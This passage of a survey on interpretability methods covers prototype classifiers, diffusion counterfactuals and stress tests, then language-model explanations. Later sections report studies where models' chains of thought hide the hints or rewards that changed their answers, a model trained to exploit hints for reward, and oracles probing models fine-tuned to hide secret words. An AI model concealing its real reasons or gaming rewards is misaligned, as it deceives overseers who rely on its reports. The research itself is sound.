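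Training adjusts the encoder's last block, so the encoder isn't completely frozen. With that block frozen too, the success rate changed by at most 3.9 points on every dataset, but accuracy on birds fell from 85.9% to 75.5%. Users have to choose between the higher accuracy and an encoder they can share unchanged with other tasks.

### Prototypes instead of words

Prototype classifiers learn typical image parts, called prototypes, without naming them. They explain a prediction by showing which parts of the image resemble which prototypes. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that these classifiers are harder to evaluate than concept bottlenecks because no dataset specifies what the prototypes should be.

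Most earlier prototype classifiers trained the encoder and the prototypes together. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026), which applies prototypes to images of the digestive tract, points out that this makes it impossible to tell whether good results come from the prototypes or from a well-adapted encoder. If the encoder is frozen, researchers can isolate the effect of the prototypes by comparing the classifier with others that use the same features.

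*Tell me why* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic et al., 2025) introduces ProtoFM, which trains about a million parameters on top of a frozen encoder. A small network transforms the vector for each image patch, and the model computes the cosine similarity between the transformed vector and every prototype. The presence of prototype $n$ in the image, $h_n$, is the average of its highest similarities. The score for class $d$ is $\sum_n W_{dn} h_n$, where no weight is negative, so a prototype can't count against a class. Additional training objectives make a patch match the same prototype after its colour or position changes, and keep the number of prototypes small.

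With DINOv2 as the encoder, ProtoFM correctly identified 86.3% of the birds in CUB, compared with 89.6% for an ordinary linear head. It used 74 prototypes in total and about 6 per prediction. On 196 models of car, its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 88.2% for the linear head. For detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, with an encoder trained on such images, its AUC was 0.861, compared with 0.884 for the linear head. *DINO-QPM* (2026) describes another small interpretable classifier on a frozen DINO encoder that is more accurate than a linear head on DINOv2, so making a classifier interpretable doesn't always reduce its accuracy.

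Turbé and colleagues also tested older prototype models on artificial birds whose distinguishing parts are known, and the models failed in different ways. PIP-Net's prototypes were very consistent, each landing on the same part of the bird across images. But they often didn't show the parts that distinguished the classes, and PIP-Net scored zero on the test for this. People who judged the models by consistency would have trusted PIP-Net most. ProtoViT did well on many tests, but its individual prototypes often landed on different parts in different images. On average, 504 of its prototypes contributed to each prediction, while the explanations shown to people usually include three or four.

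To expose this last problem, Turbé and colleagues recommend showing the share of the class score that the displayed prototypes account for. If four displayed prototypes contribute 0.9 to a class score of 3, the user sees 30% of the explanation. The same figure would be useful for a concept bottleneck that lists only its top five concepts.

ProtoFM's weakness is consistency, where it scored 0.65 out of 1, better than ProtoViT but worse than PIP-Net. Its prototypes also have no names, so users have to name them and can choose the wrong word, just as a concept bottleneck can attach the wrong word to a score. For example, someone who sees four patches of yellow breast feathers may conclude that the prototype means "yellow" when the model is matching the texture.

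## Generating counterfactual images and test sets

Someone could test whether a prototype matches the yellow colour of feathers or their texture by turning the feathers grey, keeping the texture, and running the classifier again. Counterfactual methods search for changes like this automatically. In recent years, researchers have mostly used pretrained diffusion models to generate the changed images.

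### The smallest realistic change

Let $f(x)$ be a classifier's score for image $x$, positive for its current answer and negative for the alternative. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the search for a counterfactual $\tilde x$ as

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde x) < 0, \quad \tilde x \in \mathcal{M}$$

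where $d$ is a distance and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images.

Counterfactual images must be realistic to explain what a classifier has learned. For example, a linear classifier might take a greyscale photograph of 50,176 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and give each pixel a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. A score of 5 means it is over 99% confident. Changing each pixel by 0.01 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 50,176 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 5, which is enough to reach the decision boundary, yet nobody would see the difference. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, and it doesn't show people which features the classifier uses.

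No formula defines $\mathcal{M}$, so in practice an image counts as realistic if a generator could plausibly have produced it.

### Steering a diffusion model with the classifier

A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to an image. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which steers this process with the gradients of the classifier being explained. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *MaskDiME*, describe a faster version:

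1. Add noise to the photograph, but only partly, so that its layout survives. With noise $\epsilon$, the result is $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as $t$ rises. MaskDiME starts at step 60 of 200.
2. Estimate the clean image $x_t$ by subtracting the predicted noise and rescaling. An ordinary classifier needs this estimate because it has not learned to read noisy images.
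3. Compute a loss on the estimate:

$$L = \lambda_c L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_p L_{\text{perc}} + \lambda_1 \lVert x_t - x \rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the classifier gives the target answer. The other two measure the distance between the images, one using a neural network's representations of them and one using their pixels.

4. Remove a little noise, shifting the result in the direction that lowers $L$.
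5. Keep the change only where the classifier's gradient is strongest, and restore the original elsewhere.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise is left, then run the classifier on the finished image. If its answer hasn't changed, try again with a larger $\lambda_c$.

MaskDiME is over 30 times faster than DiME because it gets each clean estimate in a single denoising step instead of a chain of them. On photographs of faces, MaskDiME changed a smile classifier's prediction in 100% of cases, compared with 97.2% for DiME. On ImageNet photographs of sorrel horses and zebras, MaskDiME succeeded in 99.7% of cases, while DiME succeeded in none.

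Without the masks, strong guidance still flipped every smile prediction but left visible artefacts. Guo and colleagues chose the mask sizes by hand, starting from the top 5% of pixels for smiles and 10% for most other tasks, so a small edited area is not evidence that the classifier relies on a small area.

### Edits along a named direction

CLIP offers a way to choose the change in advance. If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the embeddings of "a bird on water" and "a bird on land", one can move an image's embedding from land towards water:

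$$z' = z + \delta\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

Adding $\delta(t_1 - t_2)$ to an image's CLIP embedding changes the score of a linear head with weights $w$ by $\delta\, w \cdot (t_1 - t_2)$. If the score is −1 and the dot product is 0.4, a step of $\delta = 2.5$ reaches the decision boundary at 0. This calculation needs no generator, but it produces a vector rather than an image, and there may be no real photograph with a similar embedding. Kazmierczak and colleagues describe methods that use CLIP to find directions for named concepts, including one that edits images through the generator StyleGAN.

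*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model to turn a frozen encoder's vectors back into images. The model also receives a code computed from the original photograph, which preserves details such as pose and layout. The directions for editing the vectors come from an existing sparse autoencoder on CLIP, with names assigned by CLIP-Dissect. Each edit moves one feature to the highest or lowest value it takes in real data. On a simple synthetic dataset, the method made about 48 counterfactuals per second, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 for the slowest gradient-based methods.

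To test whether the method finds what a classifier uses, the team trained a linear head on DINOv3 to distinguish fireboats from lifeboats, filtering the training photographs so that a jet of water predicted the class. They then approximated the head with a linear model on the CLIP features and tried many edits. The water-jet edit flipped the approximation for 444 images, but only 109 of the decoded images flipped the real classifier. In 92 of these, the intended feature had also moved in the right direction. A feature named "hertfordshire" had the second most flips in the approximation, 309, but only 4 passed both checks. Ranking features by their flips in the approximation alone would have greatly overstated its importance.

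Other methods put the instruction into words. *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) introduces TIME, which learns a new "word" for each of the classifier's answers from the images that received that answer. To edit a photograph, TIME finds the noise and words that would reproduce it, replaces the word for the classifier's current answer with the word for another answer, and generates the image again. TIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but a learned word may capture everything its training images have in common, so the swap can change several things at once.

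Current image editors can make a change from a written instruction. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses FLUX.2 and Gemini Image this way. To check each edit, a detector and a segmentation model outline the object named in the instruction. The edit passes only if the image changed enough inside the outline and little outside it.

### The generator's part in the explanation

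The main objection to these methods is that the change may reflect patterns in the generator's training images and not what the classifier uses. Suppose a generator turns a duck on a pond into a gull on a beach, and the classifier's answer changes to "gull". This shows that the whole edit was enough to change the answer, but not whether the classifier responded to the bill or the beach. The generator may have added the beach only because it learned from photographs of gulls on beaches.

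Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, show that the two influences can pull in opposite directions. At each step of generation, they compare the direction $v$ in which the generator would move the image with the push $u$ from the classifier. If the two conflict, they split $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part at right angles to it, and multiply the part along $v$ by $1 - \beta$, where

$$\beta = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5}\right)$$

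With $v = (1, 0)$ and $u = (-1, 1)$, the cosine is −0.71, so $\beta = 1$ and only (0, 1) remains. With $u = (-1, 4)$, the cosine is −0.24 and about half of the opposing part remains. Removing some or all of the opposing part makes the images more natural, and 99.6% of them still flip the smile classifier. But if a classifier relies on something the generator rarely produces, such as a copyright tag on a face, the discarded part may be what the user needed to see. The final image would then flip the classifier through some other change.

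*CLEAR* treats this as a problem of image quality. *Looking in the mirror* (2025), by contrast, argues that explanations made with generative models often don't match the classifier's decision logic, and cites work that prioritizes faithfulness over plausibility.

Steering with the classifier's gradient lets unexpected cues appear, though it doesn't remove the objection. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with a smile classifier. One counterfactual changes the mouth, while another leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. The study calls the second one "false" because a watermark has nothing to do with smiling, but it may be the more valuable explanation, since it suggests that the classifier has learned a shortcut.

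In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) generate counterfactual medical images without using a classifier. They learn which factors two sets of images share and which are specific to one set, such as healthy people or patients, then swap only the specific ones. They present independence from a classifier's biases as an advantage. For explaining a classifier, however, these images are more useful as a baseline. If classifier-guided edits look the same, they may show only how the two classes differ in the data.

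A more direct check is to apply each part of an edit separately. Suppose the full edit raises the gull probability from 5% to 90%, while the beach alone raises it to 80% and the new bill alone raises it to 10%. Then the classifier depends mostly on the background for this photograph.

### What FID and LPIPS measure

Papers on counterfactuals usually report two image-quality scores. The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two collections of images. One runs both through a standard network, computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting vectors for each collection, and calculates

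$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

A low FID means the counterfactuals, as a group, resemble real photographs. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures the distance between two images' activations in a network, with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. A low value means the counterfactual looks like the original.

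Neither formula includes the classifier being explained, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would score a perfect 0 on both while explaining nothing. Adding the flip rate as a third measure rules out such a method, but images altered with invisible adversarial noise can still score well on all three.

FID also gives better (lower) scores to counterfactuals that leave most of the image unchanged. To reduce this bias, some papers split the photographs in half and compare the counterfactuals of one half with the originals of the other. For MaskDiME's smile edits, this raises FID from 0.71 to 3.29, although part of the rise may come from using fewer images.

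Bender and colleagues (2025) tested fidelity more directly. They added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that the tag correlated with smiling, then trained a classifier on the photographs. They generated counterfactuals with four diffusion methods, including their own, SCE. They then trained a second network to imitate the classifier and checked whether the same counterfactuals also flipped its predictions. Finally, they retrained the classifier using the counterfactuals and measured how many of its errors on untagged data disappeared.

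| Method | Flipped the classifier | Of these, also flipped the copy | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME flipped the classifier's prediction far more often than ACE did, but most of its images exploited quirks of one particular network, even though a diffusion model generated them. The copy test may favour SCE, which uses an imitation of the classifier for steering. The retraining results don't have this problem, and they agree with the copy test's. Bender and colleagues (2026) add that a meaningless pattern can sometimes fool both networks, so passing the copy test doesn't prove that a change is meaningful.

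### Test sets that vary one factor

A counterfactual explains one prediction. Making the same kind of change to many images and counting how often the predicted class changes can show how often a classifier depends on the changed feature. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) adds or removes a suspected shortcut, such as a surgical marker beside a skin lesion, and measures how the predictions change.

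A count of changed predictions needs a control, because artefacts in generated images can alone flip a prediction. Suppose someone replaces the background in 200 photographs of birds and 60 predictions change (30%). As a control, the same editor replaces each background with another scene of the same kind, changing the pixels by the same amount on average, and 8 predictions change (4%). About 26 percentage points can therefore be attributed to the change of background. With 200 photographs, the uncertainty is roughly 7 points either way.

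The subtraction removes only the effects that both edits share. If the new backgrounds also altered the light on the birds and the control edits did not, the 26 points include the effect of the light. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) discusses the related worry that generated images may carry a hidden visual signature tied to the attribute under test. Repeating the experiment with a second generator, or with real birds pasted onto real backgrounds, would help detect such effects.

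The best evidence that a generated test set predicts real failures comes from medicine. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro et al., 2026) trained 18 pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners and tested them on X-rays from another's. It also used a generator to make the first manufacturer's X-rays look like the second's. The changes in performance on the generated images correlated at 0.93 with the changes on real ones. Sharpening the images, the best simple alternative, gave a correlation of 0.30.

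The 0.93 correlation pools two situations, one in which performance fell on the new scanner and one in which it rose, and that difference alone would produce a high correlation. Agreement on the ranking was lower, with a Kendall's tau of 0.49 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). For mammograms, the correlation was 0.69, and the generated images understated the drop in performance. The generator was a variational autoencoder built for this task and trained on X-rays from both manufacturers' scanners, so the result may not carry over to a general image generator and an unfamiliar scanner.

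*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses general-purpose models throughout to generate difficult test images. GPT-6 Luna edits a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" by adding another object, an adjective or a new setting. SDXL, an image generator, draws the edited captions, and an object detector checks that each image still contains a dragonfly. From the images that pass, the method keeps the one that is hardest for a ResNet-50 to classify, then edits its caption again, for up to three rounds. On the resulting images, the accuracy of other, mostly stronger classifiers fell by about 45%.

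This method finds failures efficiently, but the 45% does not measure reliance on backgrounds. The captions vary three things, the method selects difficult images, and the comparison is with real photographs, so SDXL's artefacts also contribute to the drop.

### Describing groups of errors in words

A model's existing errors can suggest what to vary in a test set. *HiBug2* (2025) distinguishes two approaches. Some methods group the misclassified images by their CLIP embeddings and look for words that describe each group. Others have a vision-language model tag every image with attributes, such as the time of day, and search for combinations of tags for which the model being tested makes many errors.

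Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 bird photographs wrong. The description "a bird at dusk" fits 50 photographs, of which the classifier gets 15 wrong (30%), compared with 85 of the other 950 (9%). Someone who tries 200 descriptions should expect about 10 to pass a 5% significance test by chance, so an apparent weakness like this one may not be real. Choosing the descriptions on one half of the photographs and measuring the error rates on the other half guards against this. *GH-ESD* (2025), which covers object detection and segmentation, uses a language model to help propose reasons for failure, a vision-language model to find the cases that fit, and a statistical test to check whether errors are really more common in those cases.

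The descriptions can also be too coarse. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that summaries from captioning models often miss subtler errors. If the classifier fails only on birds lit from behind, the description "a bird at dusk" will fit many photographs that the classifier gets right and exclude backlit birds at noon.

An accurate description of the images a model gets wrong may still not identify the cause of the errors, because a fixed collection of photographs rarely varies one thing at a time. *FailureAtlas* (2025) also stresses this limitation. For example, if a model makes errors on photographs of birds at dusk, those photographs might mostly show owls. Generating the same birds at dusk and at noon, with control edits of equal size, would show whether the light or the species causes the errors.

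## Asking a model to explain itself in words

Unlike an image classifier, a model that writes text can answer questions about its mistakes. Someone can show a vision-language model a photograph of a duck, ask for the species, and then ask for the reasons. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2021 that such fluent explanations may lack grounding, and so be plausible without being faithful.

### What ties the words to the computation

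There are three main ways to get such an explanation. In the table, $x$ is the input, $a$ the answer, $r$ the explanation and $h$ an activation recorded while the model processes $x$.

| Procedure | What happens | Link between the words and the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale after the answer | The model picks $a$ from $x$, then writes $r$ from $x$ and $a$ | The words come too late to affect the answer |
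| Chain of thought | The model writes $r$ from $x$, then picks $a$ from $x$ and $r$ | The answer can depend on the words, but also directly on the input |
| Text from activations | A second model, the reader, writes $r$ from $h$ | The words can depend on part of the computation, which the answer may or may not use |

Suppose a model classifies an image as a duck based on the pond in the background. It may still generate a rationale about the flat bill and webbed feet, because that is how people justify the word "duck". Deleting the rationale would not change the answer.

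When a model writes a chain of thought, the pond can affect the answer directly, so that the written steps make no difference. It can also affect the answer through the text, by leading the model to write "the bill looks flat", which may then lead it to answer "duck". In that case, changing the sentence would change the answer, even though the reasoning never mentions the pond.

Researchers test how much an answer depends on a chain of thought by cutting the chain short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier work on Claude models in which this dependence varied substantially between tasks. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) objects that an edited chain is unlike the text the model normally produces, and that a hidden factor may influence both the chain and the answer.

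### Whether these explanations are built in

Kazmierczak and colleagues class both rationales and chains of thought as built-in explanations because the model itself produces the text, either through an added component or by changing how it reaches its answer. This classification is based on where an explanation comes from, so it doesn't imply that the explanation is faithful.

A stricter test is whether the model has to compute its answer from the explanation alone. A concept bottleneck model passes, although its concept scores can also encode other information. A rationale written after the answer fails. An ordinary chain of thought also fails, because the model can still use the original input when it picks the answer.

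One can design a system that comes closer to passing. For example, one model could describe a photograph and another could name the bird from the description alone. The description would contain everything about the photograph that the second model can use, but nobody would know why the first model described it that way. Young cites a method that translates a question into a program, such as Python code, and runs the program to get the answer. The program explains the last step exactly, but the translation into code remains opaque, and many open-ended questions can't be translated this way.

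### Planting a hint

Nobody can list everything that influenced an answer, but researchers can add one influence themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to that option.
4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases acknowledges the hint.

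Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They added biasing features to the prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or worked examples whose correct options followed a positional pattern. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought.

Even models trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering can fail to mention what changed their answers. Anthropic tested two such models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Further training that rewarded only correct answers modestly increased how often models acknowledged hints, but the gains levelled off. A model trained instead to exploit hints for reward mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of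 the time.

Young ran a larger test in 2026, with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, mostly on academic subjects. Text hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model uses per token was a poor predictor of its rate.

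The choice of judge also affected the results. Young's alternative method first searched the reasoning for keywords and accepted any match, then sent the remaining cases to three language models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a different ranking of the hints.

| Hint in favour of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Keywords, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You" chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
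| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears as the answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint went from second-lowest to highest, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of the professor, while Sonnet was asked whether the reasoning depends on the hint. If a chain of thought notes the professor's view but argues for the same answer on other grounds, the keyword search counts it and Sonnet may not. An acknowledgment rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states whether it measured mentions of the hint or reliance on it.

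Differences in judging also make studies harder to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's. The higher score doesn't show that the model became more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, Young's judge probably applied a broader definition, and the provider may have updated the model between the two tests.

These rates include some cases where the answer would have changed anyway, and in those cases omitting the hint doesn't make the reasoning inaccurate. As with edited images, a control can estimate how many such cases there are, here by adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the hint.

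The measured rate of acknowledgment also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning or the final answer. In a keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning and 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found that models acknowledged the hint in neither place in 11.8% of the cases where they followed it. Young describes the gap between reasoning and final answers as suppression, but final answers are often short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will miss most of these hints.

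A model that often acknowledges one kind of hint may not do so for another. Young cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Even when a model acknowledges a hint, the rest of its stated reasoning may be wrong about what it did.

### Hints inside an image

Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the test to models that read images. They asked which of two objects was closer to the camera and added hints in the text or in the picture, for example by thickening the box around one object. The reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, mentioned the hints much more often than models without reinforcement learning for reasoning, which almost never did. But the reasoning models mentioned hints in the picture less often than hints in the text.

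Some reasoning chains that didn't mention the hint still showed signs of its influence. They reasoned correctly towards the right answer, then abruptly gave the wrong one. A person can notice this contradiction without knowing which hint to look for. But consistent reasoning doesn't prove that a hint had no influence, since many other chains argued smoothly for the wrong answer.

Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested four open models on pictures of coloured polygons. For each model, they kept the pictures where it named the polygon's colour correctly without a hint. They then added marks that suggested a wrong colour to each picture. In another condition, they also added a sentence that suggested the same wrong colour.

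| Model | Pictures | Followed the marks (without mentioning them) | Followed marks and sentence (without mentioning either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 44 (40) | 49 (6) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 8 (2) | 24 (0) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 31 (4) | 33 (0) |
| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 15 (7) | 16 (11) |

Adding the sentence made Qwen2.5-VL-7B mention its hints far more often and follow them slightly more often. Of the 49 explanations for wrong answers, 35 mentioned only the sentence, 3 only the marks, 5 both and 6 neither. A single score for "mentions a hint" would hide that 41 of the 49 did not mention the marks.

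Asking the model to disclose more didn't solve the problem either. When the prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list its evidence and acknowledge any hints, unmentioned hints fell from 6 to 0 on 40 matched pictures, but the model still answered 39 of them wrong. On recoloured photographs, the model followed the hint more often with the same request, 95.4% of the time compared with 83.1% without it. Evaluations of such prompts should report errors as well as acknowledgments.

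These models are small, and the visual and non-visual hints differed in how noticeable they were. The experiment also doesn't show whether a model failed to identify the marks or identified them but didn't mention them.

### Why resemblance to human reasons is a poor test

Researchers usually evaluate rationales about images much more simply, by comparing the model's text with reasons people wrote for the same answer. Kazmierczak and colleagues name VQA-X as a popular benchmark for this. It contains questions about images, along with people's answers and justifications.

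BLEU, a score originally designed for machine translation, counts shared sequences of words. Let $p_n$ be the share of the model's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the human text, and let $\ell_m$ and $\ell_h$ be the lengths of the two texts. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\big(1,\; e^{\,1-\ell_h/\ell_m}\big)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of a text that is shorter than the human one. Suppose a person explains the answer "duck" with "it has a flat bill and webbed feet", and the model actually relied on the pond:

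| Model's rationale | BLEU | True of the bird? | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| it has a flat bill and webbed feet | 1 | Yes | No |
| it has a round bill and webbed feet | 0.5 | No | No |
| it is swimming on a pond | 0 | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5. The only faithful rationale scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the human one.

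CIDEr, a score designed for image captions, compares the text with several human-written ones and gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset. "Webbed feet" therefore counts for more than "it has a", which helps to identify relevant content. But neither formula includes anything the model computed, so both measure only plausibility.

Step-by-step reasoning is harder to score this way because there are many valid ways to reason to the same answer. Kazmierczak and colleagues found that many papers on chains of thought show selected examples instead. Some test the reasoning with sub-questions. Correct answers to these show that the model can perform the steps, but it may not have used them to reach its original answer.

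### Reading an activation with a language model

Some methods generate text from a model's activations, without requiring that model to report its own reasons. The simplest, Patchscopes and SelfIE (both 2024), insert an activation into a new prompt. They run the model on some text and record the vector at a chosen layer and token. They then give the model a prompt containing a placeholder, such as "?", followed by a request to describe it. As the model processes this prompt, they replace the placeholder's vector with the recorded one, and the model continues the text.

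This approach needs no training, but the model has never learned to describe its activations. LatentQA, also from 2024, trains a copy of the model on activations paired with questions and answers. The activations come from conversations in which a hidden instruction sets the assistant's behaviour, such as telling it to talk like a pirate. The researchers therefore know the right answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"

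Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, broadened this training with about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the hidden instruction, taken from LatentQA
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive
- prediction of up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations

The last task needs no labels, so researchers can create as many examples as they like from ordinary text. The training activations came from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. Training the oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

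Karvonen and colleagues add the recorded vector $v$ to the placeholder's vector $h$ instead of replacing it, and scale it to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (0, 20), $v$ is scaled to (0, 5) to match the length of $h$, and the sum is (3, 9). This scaling lets one oracle read vectors of very different sizes, including the difference between two models' activations.

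The researchers tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received the activations from a conversation that didn't reveal the word, along with a direct question about it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, in which a model secretly followed encoded instructions, the corresponding figures were 59% and 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that used only the model's text outperformed the oracle.

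### Reading or guessing

An oracle can give a correct answer that reveals nothing beyond what the text already contains. Activations hold a good deal of information about the preceding words, so the oracle may reconstruct the text and then answer from it. Researchers call this text inversion. For example, if someone asks whether a model is thinking about ducks while it processes a paragraph about ponds, the oracle may infer "yes" from the topic alone.

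To avoid this problem, the question must have an answer that isn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, such as their favourite foods. They then gave a fine-tuned model only "My name is" and a person's name, and asked an oracle trained on the original model for the other facts about that person. For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35%. The oracles therefore read something beyond the text, but most of their answers were wrong. It is unclear how high a perfect oracle would have scored, because the fine-tuned models may not have stored the facts in a form that the activations from this short prompt reveal.

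The oracles also answered with little basis, because their training hadn't taught them to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of this on the LatentQA questions. Many of the answers are hard to recover from the activations, so training on them rewards guessing and vague replies. To replace these questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the first half's text but plausibly answerable from its activations.

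This change and others, including reading five neighbouring layers at once, raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The new questions accounted for the largest single gain. Bauer and colleagues still describe hallucinations as frequent and recommend asking the same question several times. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases.

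Agreement can't reveal something that an oracle has learned not to report. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, then trained oracles on the activations of different copies. One might expect an oracle trained on a model that hides "moon" to be especially good at finding "moon". For the copies trained only on the word game and willing to give hints, the opposite happened:

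| Oracle trained on | Named the hidden word exactly |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

Probes could still detect the word inside the failing oracles, so the information reached them but didn't appear in their answers. All the oracles did worse on copies trained to refuse to reveal the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller there. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model should therefore include an oracle trained on the original model, and shouldn't treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

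### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

A question can itself suggest an answer to guess. The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced at Anthropic, works without questions. It consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation $\hat h$. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts from which the reconstructor can rebuild the original. The measure of success is $R^2$, as for sparse autoencoders, with $\bar h$ as the average activation:

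$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so their texts missed 20% to 40% of the variation. Training both models on summaries of the preceding text, before the reinforcement learning, had already brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, so a text can help the reconstructor considerably just by describing the context. Paraphrasing the finished texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against a private code between the two models.

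An explanation can contain false claims even when it allows a good reconstruction. The verbalizer often invented quotations and names, and the rate hardly changed during training. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more often right than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check these patterns only for claims about the input text, because claims about what the model was "thinking" can't be compared with any text.

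They used interventions for such claims. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and changed related words to match. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. When they scaled this difference up enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house", although the edit succeeded only about half the time.

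Adding a direction for "mouse" might make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was asked for an odd number, but its instructions included a note that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, more so than a random push did. Since the edit didn't name any number to output, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used.

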